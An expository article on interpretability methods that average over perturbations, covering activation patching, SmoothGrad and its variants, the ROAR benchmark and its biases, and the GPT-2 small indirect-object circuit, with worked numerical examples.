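# When averaging over perturbations clarifies a model's reasoning and when it hides it

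## What averaging over perturbations keeps and what it removes

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to infer what the weights do. One of their main tools is the perturbation, a deliberate change to an input, a prompt, text the model has written, or the numbers inside the network to see how the model responds. A researcher might cover part of a photograph, reword a question, or replace the output of one part of the network with zeros.

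The effect of a perturbation varies a good deal from one case to the next, so researchers usually perturb many times and average the results. They use such averages to produce heat maps of the important parts of an image, diagrams of which parts of a model carry out a task, and some of the scores that developers use to judge whether a model is behaving safely. Averaging sometimes removes noise and gives a clearer picture of what the model computes, but it can also remove variation that was itself of interest.

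### From one perturbed case to a population of them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer, and later layers take it as input. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input or activation changes by a tiny amount. Researchers use gradients for attribution, which scores how much each input feature or part of the model contributed to an output. A gradient takes little compute, but it only describes how the model responds very close to the current input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal, if the model's response happens to be flat around that input.

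Ablation is a blunter test. The researcher replaces the activation of one component with zero, with its average value, or with the value it takes on some other input, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. (With a value from another input, the usual name is activation patching.) A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the effect of replacing components S on an input x as

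s(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced),

where M is some measure of performance, such as how strongly the model prefers the right next word to a wrong one. The average effect on a behaviour B, written s(S, B), is the mean of s(S, x) over the inputs that the researcher has chosen to stand for B.

The quantity s(S, x) describes what the components did on one prompt, while s(S, B) describes a population of prompts. A researcher needs s(S, x) to find out why a model gave a strange answer to a particular prompt. Researchers looking for the circuit for a task, meaning the subset of components and connections that carries it out, normally use s(S, B). Barez and colleagues explain that researchers combine scores across inputs in such work "to reduce example-specific noise". That reasoning depends on an assumption that needs checking, that whatever differs between examples is noise.

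The choice of perturbation partly determines what an average measures. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model whose output is x₁ × x₂, at an input where both features equal 1. They apply integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both results are correct, because they compare the input with different references. Similarly, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model rather than of the model in use.

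The aggregation rule, which turns many results into one, matters just as much. It may be a mean, a mean of squares, a variance, a maximum, a quantile or a vote. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for finding where a model stores a fact, scores each internal feature on several phrasings of the same fact and reports two different power means of those scores (raise each score to a power, average, then undo the power). Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Their ordinary means are equal. A power of ½, meant to favor features that recur across phrasings, gives the first feature 1 and the second 0.25. A power of 2, meant to favor a strong effect on any one phrasing, reverses the ranking, giving the first feature 1 and the second 2.

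Researchers judge an explanation partly by its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses several measures of faithfulness, including the share of inputs on which a circuit, running without the rest of the model, gives a different output from the full model. This share is also an average, so a circuit whose output differs from the model's on 1% of inputs scores very well, even though those may be exactly the inputs a safety researcher cares about.

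### The square-root rule

Averaging reduces random error. Suppose each measurement equals a true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The mean of n measurements then has a typical error of σ/√n. With σ = 1, a hundred measurements bring the error down to 0.1 and ten thousand bring it down to 0.01, so each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many measurements. The errors must be independent, because errors that are all in the same direction, such as those from several monitors with the same blind spot, do not average out.

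*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a practical example of the rule. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a test question on one run and fail it on the next. When two typical models each answer the 164 programming problems in HumanEval once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Averaging over many answers to each problem cuts the standard error to 1 or 2 points, so the smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

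Wang notes that averaging over runs preserves the expected score, whereas majority voting changes it. If a model gets a question right on 60% of runs, a vote over many runs will almost always be right; at 40%, it will almost always be wrong. The voted score therefore measures how well the model performs with voting added, rather than on its own.

### Cancellation, heterogeneity and rarity

The same product, x₁ × x₂, shows that a mean can be misleading even without measurement error. Let x₁ be the component under test and x₂ the state of the rest of the model. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 then changes the output by x₂.

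Suppose x₂ is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The component's effects are then half +1 and half −1, so their mean is 0 and their mean square is 1. Because of this cancellation, a component that moves the output by one unit on every prompt gets the same average score as one that does nothing. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of fast approximations to activation patching, found that effects frequently cancel across a set of prompts in real models. The study measured this with a cancellation ratio, which is 1 minus the absolute value of the summed effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 in the example above and 0 when all effects have the same sign. Three effects of +1 and one of −1 give 0.5.

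Their remedy was to average the sizes of the effects and ignore the signs. This stops effects of opposite sign from cancelling, but it also stops errors from cancelling. If a component has no effect and each measurement has an error of +1 or −1, the mean shrinks towards 0 as more measurements are added, but the mean square stays at 1, the same value as for the component that matters on every prompt.

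The size of a response also doesn't show how it relates to the final result. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compared pairs of images that differ in one factor, such as the background, and revealed both images step by step. A difference in the model's output during this process can agree with the final difference, oppose it, or appear in the middle and vanish by the end. In an audit of 72 image classifiers, *DECAF* selected cases where the total response was almost the same size but the separately measured behaviour differed. Size matched the observed behaviour in 35.0% of these cases, about what guessing among three equally common kinds would give. Keeping the three kinds of response separate raised the figure to 96.4%.

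Now let x₂ be 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half. The mean effect is 0.5, but no prompt has an effect of 0.5. This is called heterogeneity, where the average pools cases that the model handles differently and may describe none of them. Adding more prompts only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Reporting the spread alongside the mean is a direct check, and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) does this by taking the variance of individual effects around their average. Here the variance is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the typical deviation is as large as the average.

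Products of this kind are a real concern. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined the causal theory behind activation patching and found that a component's patching score always includes interaction effects, which measure how far its influence depends on the state of other components. They argue that the size and sign of these effects are a warning that a conclusion may hold for some prompts and fail for others, so the effects should not be treated as a nuisance to remove.

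The loss of rare cases is the hardest to notice. Let x₂ be 1 on one prompt in 1,000 and 0 on all the others. The probability that a random sample of 100 prompts contains no such case is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The sample's mean, variance and maximum are then all 0. It takes about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one such case. If a sample of 100 contains exactly one, its mean is 0.01, ten times the true value. The case would occur about 1,000 times a day in a model that handles a million daily requests.

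Barez and colleagues propose measuring behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which a component's effect exceeds some minimum size. This helps a little, because it can distinguish cases that have the same mean. An average effect of 0.01 could come from an effect of 0.01 on every prompt, or from an effect of 1 on one prompt in a hundred. With the minimum set at 0.5, coverage is 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. But coverage is computed from the same sample as the mean, so it leaves out effects on prompts that weren't sampled. To go beyond the sample, a researcher has to assume something about the distribution's tail, where rare and extreme effects lie, and extrapolate.

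### Inputs the model never meets

All of this depends on the perturbed cases being fair examples of how the model works, and they may not be. A photograph with a grey square over the middle is unlike most photographs, and an activation combined from two different runs may be unlike any the network produces by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a tiny network with four input numbers and three hidden units. Each hidden unit stays at zero until its own input passes a threshold, and a positive total means "class A". There are two natural examples of class A and two of class B, and the third hidden unit stays at zero on all four. The researchers subtracted the average B input from the average A input, a standard way to find a direction that should turn B into A, and added the result to each B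 example. Both flipped to A, so the success rate was 100%. One flipped through the first hidden unit, which also responds to a natural A example, but the other flipped only because the third unit switched on. A researcher looking at the success rate would conclude that the direction captures how the network recognises class A, which is true for only one of the two flips.

Averaging contributed to the problem by turning variation in the data into an unnatural activation in the experiment. The two A examples are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so their mean is (½, ½, 1, 0), and no natural example has ½ in each of the first two places.

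Researchers have not settled how common this is in real models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) took four language models, planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and ran 1,405,500 interventions. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through them. Distrusting activations that lie far from natural ones failed as a safeguard. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance in all four models, because successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

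The results were more reassuring in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units working outside their natural range. The exception was the larger Qwen2.5-7B, also unmodified. Liu and Chen ran an automated search for effective interventions in this model and barred it from the directions that carry the real signal. The search still found some that worked on a grammar task, and about 30% of those successes depended on activity outside the natural range. These successes are only candidates for wrong-mechanism results. The low figures for the other models do not fully rule out such results either, because the check cannot reliably detect a pathway in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

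### Noise or computation?

How to interpret an average over perturbations depends on whether the variation it removed was measurement noise or part of the model's computation. Repeating the measurement on the same case, with everything else held fixed, can often show which it was. Variation among the repeats comes from the measurement, while differences between cases that persist after many repeats come from the model, at least under that perturbation.

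Wang splits the total variance of test scores into two parts: the average variance between runs on the same question, and the variance between questions in their average score. Averaging over runs reduces only the first part. For example, two models could both score 50%, one by always getting the same half of the questions right and the other by having an even chance on every question. Their total variances are also equal, at 0.25, so it takes repeated runs to tell them apart. After a hundred runs per question, the first model's averages are still all 0 or 1, while the second's cluster around 0.5.

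Méloux and colleagues come close to running this test on a model's internals. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact patching effect of each connection, one input at a time. With the input and the replacement fixed, nothing in that calculation is random, so differences between inputs cannot be sampling error. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. When they used a popular gradient-based approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They attribute the extra relative spread to approximation error, which better methods could reduce. The rest is real variation in the connection's effect from one input to another. The exact calculation takes a lot of compute, and they ran it only on this small model and two simple tasks.

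If a connection's exact effect has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then by the square-root rule, averaging over a hundred inputs estimates the mean to within about 0.05. That is accurate enough to rank the connection against others for the task as a whole. But the effect on any single input will still typically differ from the mean by 0.5, however many inputs are averaged.

Whether the test classes variation as noise or as computation depends on what the researcher wants to know. When a model samples its words at random, a researcher estimating its accuracy can treat the differences between runs as noise, as Wang reasonably does. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model will ever write something dangerous has to count even one bad run in a thousand as a result.

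## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image

The simplest heat map for an image classifier is a gradient map, which shows the gradient of the network's score for one class, such as "gazelle", with respect to each pixel. For most networks the map is somewhat brighter around the animal, but it is grainy, with many scattered bright pixels that have no obvious connection to the animal.

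In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed removing the grain by averaging gradients over noisy copies of a single image. The worry is that the grain may be part of what the network computes. Pooling unlike inputs is not a worry here because all the copies come from one image, whereas the circuit researchers in the next section average scores across many different prompts.

### The method and its first evidence

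SmoothGrad adds random noise to every pixel of the image, computes the gradient map of the noisy copy, repeats this with fresh noise, and takes the mean of the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)].

Here M(x) is the gradient map for image x, n is the number of noisy copies, and each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad doesn't change the network, and it takes about n times as much compute as a single gradient.

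The user has to choose the noise level σ and the number of copies n. On Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred the maps they got with σ at 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, though the ideal level varied by image. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" proposes that gradient maps look grainy because the class score fluctuates with changes to the image too small to see, so a gradient taken at one point mostly picks up "essentially meaningless local variations". The paper tests this by tracking the derivatives for one pixel as an image changes in small steps into a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives still swung widely. This is expected in networks made of ReLU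 units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

The evidence that averaging helped was visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked through a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps or integrated gradients, with the highlights on the object rather than the background. They had no correct answer to compare the maps with. Averaging could produce a clean map by uncovering the parts of the image that the network uses, but it could also do so by merely discarding fine detail. The researchers acknowledged that the grain in the plain gradient maps might faithfully describe the network, and that the smoothing might work for some other reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

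### What the average estimates

The identity mentioned earlier, that the mean of the gradients over noisy copies is the gradient of a smoothed model, takes only a few lines to derive. Define a second model, f_σ, whose output for an image is the original model's average output over all noisy copies of it:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

Now move x by a small step h. The change in f_σ is the average of the changes f(x + h + ε) − f(x + ε), since a difference between two averages is the average of the differences. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

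∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side using n noisy copies of the image. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a formal proof for models with bounded outputs.

Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, implies that for Gaussian noise the expected gradient equals the covariance between the noise and the model's output, divided by σ². With one input, this is the slope of the line that best fits the model's outputs on the noisy copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the lemma to show that, with enough samples, SmoothGrad is equivalent to C-LIME, which fits such a linear model explicitly. A SmoothGrad map therefore summarizes the model with a linear approximation over a neighbourhood whose size the user sets by choosing σ.

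A function with one input shows what averaging removes. Let f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), a straight trend with a small ripple. Its gradient is 1 + 2cos(20x), which swings between −1 and 3 and equals 3 at x = 0. Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 multiplies the cosine term by e^(−(20 × 0.15)²/2) = e^(−4.5), or about 0.011. The smoothed gradient at 0 is then 1 + 2 × 0.011, or about 1.02, almost exactly the slope of the trend. In general, averaging multiplies a wave of frequency k by e^(−k²σ²/2), so a slower ripple with k = 2 would keep about 96% of its size.

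The table compares several aggregation rules at x = 0, for this function and for the same trend without a ripple.

| Aggregation rule | f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) | f(x) = x |
|--|--|--|
| Single gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Mean (SmoothGrad) | 1.02 | 1 |
| Mean of absolute values | 1.45 | 1 |
| Mean of squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 3.04 | 1 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 2.00 | 0 |

The mean is nearly the same for both functions, so a researcher who sees only the mean cannot tell whether there is a ripple or whether it matters. Whether the ripple matters depends on how the output is used. Suppose a classifier labels an input positive when f(x) is above 0.16. At x = 0.08, the trend alone would give 0.08, but the ripple raises the output to 0.18, which changes the label from negative to positive. At x = 0.24, the ripple lowers the output from 0.24 to 0.14, which changes the label from positive to negative.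 If the threshold were 5 instead, the ripple could not change any decision near x = 0, but the smoothed gradient at 0 would still be 1.02.

The identity holds only if the gradients keep their signs until after the averaging. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, because the sign of a gradient often depends on the context. A white ball on a dark background, for instance, has positive gradients where a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones. Taking absolute values of the finished map doesn't affect the identity, but taking them for each noisy copy breaks it, as Sarpong and Commey point out, because the average of the absolute values is not the absolute value of the average. In the example, downward slopes then no longer cancel upward ones, so the result, 1.45, is not the slope of the smoothed model. Squaring each gradient before averaging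 also breaks the identity.

VarGrad, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines alongside SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) expands both methods as Taylor series, sums of terms built from higher and higher derivatives. SmoothGrad's series is the plain gradient plus corrections from higher derivatives. These corrections can be large. In the example, the first is −9, three times the size of the gradient. The identity shows that SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient, contrary to the paper's conclusion that it does not really do so, and the corrections are the form that the smoothing takes in a Taylor series.

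Their more useful finding is that VarGrad's series contains no first-order term. If a feature raises the score in exact proportion to its value, its gradient is the same on every noisy copy and its VarGrad score is 0, however steep the slope. Changing the trend in the example from x to 100x would leave the variance at 2.00. VarGrad therefore measures only the fluctuation in the gradient, which SmoothGrad averages away to leave the steady slope.

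### Removing pixels and retraining

A natural way to test a heat map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls, but accuracy may fall simply because the altered images are unnatural inputs of the kind described earlier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the highest-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly, so lower accuracy means a better map.

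When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.5% with retraining. Most of the drop without retraining came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

The researchers tested three ways of making a single map: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. They also made each kind of map for 15 noisy copies of an image and combined the 15 maps by taking their mean, the mean of their squares, or their variance. They built 540 altered datasets from three image collections and trained five networks on each.

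The single maps did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and often worse. They also did no better than a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. Averaging the maps with SmoothGrad was no better than random either, and for plain and integrated gradients it was worse than a single map, despite taking 15 times as much computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three collections, for every kind of map. Squaring a single map without averaging brought it only slightly above random, so the large gain came from squaring and averaging together.

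The maps that kept the fluctuations did well, while the maps that averaged them away did no better than chance. These results seem to count heavily against the idea that the fluctuations are meaningless. A mean of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, which would make the two successful rules, the mean of squares and the variance, nearly identical. The scores from both rules would then consist almost entirely of fluctuation.

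The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the plain average. In the worked example the gradient has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so by the square-root rule the mean of 15 copies has a typical error of 0.37, compared with 0.20 for 50 copies. Even 50 may be too few for an exact map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that maps made from 50 and from 800 copies looked alike but still differed pixel by pixel. Researchers can also mean different quantities by "SmoothGrad", since Hooker and colleagues note that the squared version, which the 2017 paper never describes, is the default in the code released with that paper.

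### Blurring a map improves its ROAR score

A more serious objection concerns ROAR itself. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished attribution maps before ranking the pixels. The blur uses only the map, without the image, label or network, so it cannot make the map more informative about the network, but it usually improved the ROAR score.

The proof that blurring adds no information uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If one quantity is computed only from a second, perhaps with some unrelated randomness, it cannot contain more information about a third quantity than the second does. So for any given image, the blurred map contains at most as much information about the model as the original map. But a ROAR score depends on how much information about the label remains in the picture after the removal, and the theorem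 does not rule out a less informative map removing more of that information.

Song and colleagues use a two-pixel image to prove that ROAR can rate an uninformative map above a faithful one. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel. Suppose the model is equally likely to rely on either pixel. A faithful map ranks the pixel the model relies on top, and ROAR removes that pixel. Half the time this is the second pixel and the label is still readable, so the best possible retrained classifier averages 75% accuracy. A map that always ranks the first pixel top contains no information about the model, but removing that pixel lowers accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, so ROAR rates this map as better.

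Something similar happens in photographs because objects occupy connected areas. In a control experiment on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the researchers removed pixels without using any attribution map. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random positions, the retrained network still reached 62% accuracy, because the remaining scattered pixels still roughly show the bird. When they removed a single random rectangle covering 90% of the image, accuracy fell to 5%. The rectangle therefore looks like an excellent explanation on ROAR, even though neither procedure depends on how the model works.

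The main experiment covered three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring the map with a Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them, and a filter that replaces each value with the highest value nearby lowered it in 74. Under ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the label, the counts were 78 and 76. These counts don't measure the size of the change, and some of the differences were small. Blurring made no consistent difference to Grad-CAM maps, which come from a late layer of the network and are already coarse.

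Across the unblurred maps, the patchiness of a map (the total difference between neighbouring pixels) accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This correlation alone does not prove a bias, since good maps might tend to be less patchy. Together with the blurring experiment, though, it makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad much harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two rules seem to remove whole objects, which improves a method's ROAR score. Some of the two rules' lead may be real, but a fair comparison would need equally blurry maps.

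Despite its name, SmoothGrad did not benefit from this bias. It smooths the model's response across similar inputs and never mixes the values of neighbouring pixels in a map, so two adjacent pixels can keep very different scores however many copies go into the average.

### Where the grain comes from

If removal tests cannot show whether the fluctuations matter, we can instead look for what causes them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that grain reflects a network's real reliance on fine detail. A network whose output changes sharply between similar images has strong high-frequency components, like the ripple in the worked example. According to a theorem in the paper, these components reappear as fine grain in the gradient map when neighbouring pixels in the data tend to be alike, as in photographs.

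To measure the grain they use the expected frequency. A map can be split into waves, from broad patches to pixel-sized speckle, and the expected frequency is the average frequency weighted by the power at each one:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. They then trained sets of networks that differed only in how sharply each unit switches on, replacing the corner in the ReLU function with a more or less gentle curve. The sharper the corner, the higher the expected frequency, on all four of the datasets they tried.

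They also define an explanation gap. Any method that smooths a map in effect describes a substitute model, and the gap is the squared distance between the gradients of the substitute and the real model, summed over the training data. In the worked example, x = 0 contributes (3 − 1.02)², or about 3.9. Most explanation methods never specify the substitute model, so the researchers use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap. On their scale, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency of a small ReLU network from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The gap was 0.005 for the same design with gentler activation functions, 0.017 for a standard ResNet-50, and 0.001 for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

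By this measure, averaging removes over a quarter of the expected frequency in one network and almost none in another. The measure is a rough stand-in because it captures only how fine a map is on average. If smoothing moved the highlights to different pixels without changing their fineness, the measured gap would be zero. The gap is also defined with the plain gradient as the truth, even though that gradient can miss important features where the model's response is flat.

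Some evidence suggests that networks benefit from the fine detail. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks until they stopped improving, those with gentler units reached lower accuracy. This would make sense if fine detail helps with classification, but the researchers also note that ReLU networks are generally easier to train.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most of the grain is an artefact. They traced it to max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The gradient flows back only through that value's position, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. In ResNet-50, high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. The same jumps appeared in an untrained network, where they cannot reflect anything learned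 from data.

They also tested whether the fine detail in a gradient helps to predict the model's behaviour. A gradient can be used to make a linear forecast of how the output will change when the image changes slightly. Gradients with the fine detail (the high frequencies) filtered out gave forecasts almost as good as the full gradients, while shuffled, random and zero gradients did clearly worse. This is better evidence than a tidy picture because it compares the gradient with the model's actual output. But it applies only to the kinds of image change they tried, and an attacker could choose a fine-grained change that matches the discarded part of the gradient.

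Muzellec and colleagues then scored the maps by deleting and inserting pixels in order of importance, without retraining. A plain gradient map scored 0.18, SmoothGrad 0.23 and VarGrad 0.36. Filtering the fine detail out of SmoothGrad's gradients raised its score to 0.37, level with VarGrad. SmoothGrad beat a single gradient here, unlike in ROAR, but the large gain came from smoothing across the image, which Song and colleagues showed can raise a score without adding information. Another common score, μFidelity, hardly changed, and Muzellec and colleagues found that it has the opposite bias, with random maps scoring higher when they have more fine detail. Because of these biases, we can't tell from either score whether grain is real.

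The two accounts of the grain can be reconciled. Max-pooling produces grain before any training, but a trained network with max-pooling does respond to whichever pixel holds the largest value, so the gradient accurately reflects its behavior. Pooling is not the whole explanation, though, because training the same design differently can make the maps much clearer. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to withstand adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations chosen to cause mistakes. The robust version's plain gradient maps showed the outlines of objects without any smoothing. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports the same contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

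Bansal and colleagues found that as they raised the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map grew steadily more similar to the robust network's plain gradient map, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on a standard measure of image similarity. Yet the two networks behave quite differently, and the robust one classifies only 56% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. The smoothing identity may explain the growing similarity, because SmoothGrad describes a model whose response to pixel noise has been averaged out, and training has made the robust network less responsive to such noise. A user looking at the smoothed map could easily conclude that the ordinary network is more robust than it is.

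### What survives of the 2017 conjecture

The first half of the conjecture, that gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical, has held up well. The average also describes better than a single gradient how the output responds, overall, to random changes about the size of the noise. This follows from the identity and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the pictures.

Whether the fluctuations are meaningless depends on what the researcher wants to learn. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test images. To measure overlap, they took the 500 brightest pixels in each map and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was about 6% for plain gradients and 12% after averaging over 100 noisy copies. Their theory is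 consistent with this result. As σ grows, the bound on the disagreement between networks shrinks, while the bound on the distance from each network's own gradient rises in proportion to σ.

Much of what averaging removes is therefore specific to one network. A scientist using a classifier to learn which parts of a retinal photograph indicate anaemia can treat that part as noise, because a network trained on other patients would not share it. But it may explain why this network misread a particular photograph, which is what an engineer debugging it wants to know. Ye and Farnia draw the same distinction and recommend less smoothing for debugging. Even after smoothing, an overlap of 12% is low, so the scientist should not put much weight on individual pixels.

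Calling the grain "meaningless" therefore goes too far. Part of it comes from the architecture and helps little in predicting the output, but part of it changes with training, and there is some evidence that networks use fine detail to classify images. Smilkov and colleagues mention that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, and that other researchers had used this to build adversarial examples. They capped such values at the 99th percentile in their pictures, which makes a map easier to read but hides its most extreme values.

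A simple check on whether the smoothed map is a fair guide for a given image is to compare the smoothed model's decision with the original's. The smoothed model's output is the average of the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image. (Developers sometimes use smoothed classifiers for their mathematical guarantees, which a later section covers.) If the two decisions match, SmoothGrad at least describes a model that agrees with the original about that image. In the worked example with the threshold at 0.16, the two models disagree at both x = 0.08 and x = 0.24, so the smoothed gradient at those points would explain a decision that the original model did not make.

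## The GPT-2 name-prediction circuit: good on average, wrong about the model's errors

Unlike SmoothGrad, methods for finding circuits pool many different inputs. The most closely studied circuit in a language model predicts names in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. On average, the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one by almost as much as the whole model does. But it usually picks the right name even on prompts where the model picks the wrong one, so it doesn't explain most of the model's mistakes.

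### The task and the circuit

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" with the recipient's name. The right answer is the indirect object, Mary, and not the subject, John, whose name appears twice.

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers score the task by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

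GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It computes a "query" vector at the current token and a "key" vector at each earlier token, and takes the most information from tokens whose keys match the query.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for GPT-2's performance on IOI. Duplicate token heads detect that John has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn later heads' attention away from John. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. A few negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name movers mostly matter when the main ones are missing. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

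### From patched components to a circuit

Activation patching, which the researchers used in a refined form, needs two prompts. The clean prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence. The corrupted prompt typically uses the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. If patching one component's corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2, the component contributed 1.5 on that prompt.

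Patching every component separately takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

s(S, x) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a.

Here a is the component's activation, M is the logit difference, and the gradient ∂M/∂a comes from the clean run. The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. It can therefore miss a large effect where the response is flat at first. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in attention heads that already put nearly all their attention on one token, so they recompute the attention exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. They also recommend using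 the estimates to shortlist components, then patching those exactly.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned the formula into an automatic method for finding circuits, called edge attribution patching. The method scores every edge (a connection from one component to a later one) on each pair of prompts, averages the absolute scores over all the pairs, and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. Across three tasks, it was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC is a slower method that tries removing one edge at a time and leaves it out if the model's performance barely changes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of research, includes both methods.

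The scores were rough estimates of the exact patching effects. In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and were about twice as large. In the worst cases, Syed and colleagues found that the true effect levelled off as the activation approached its corrupted value, while the estimate continued in a straight line. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to account for such curvature.

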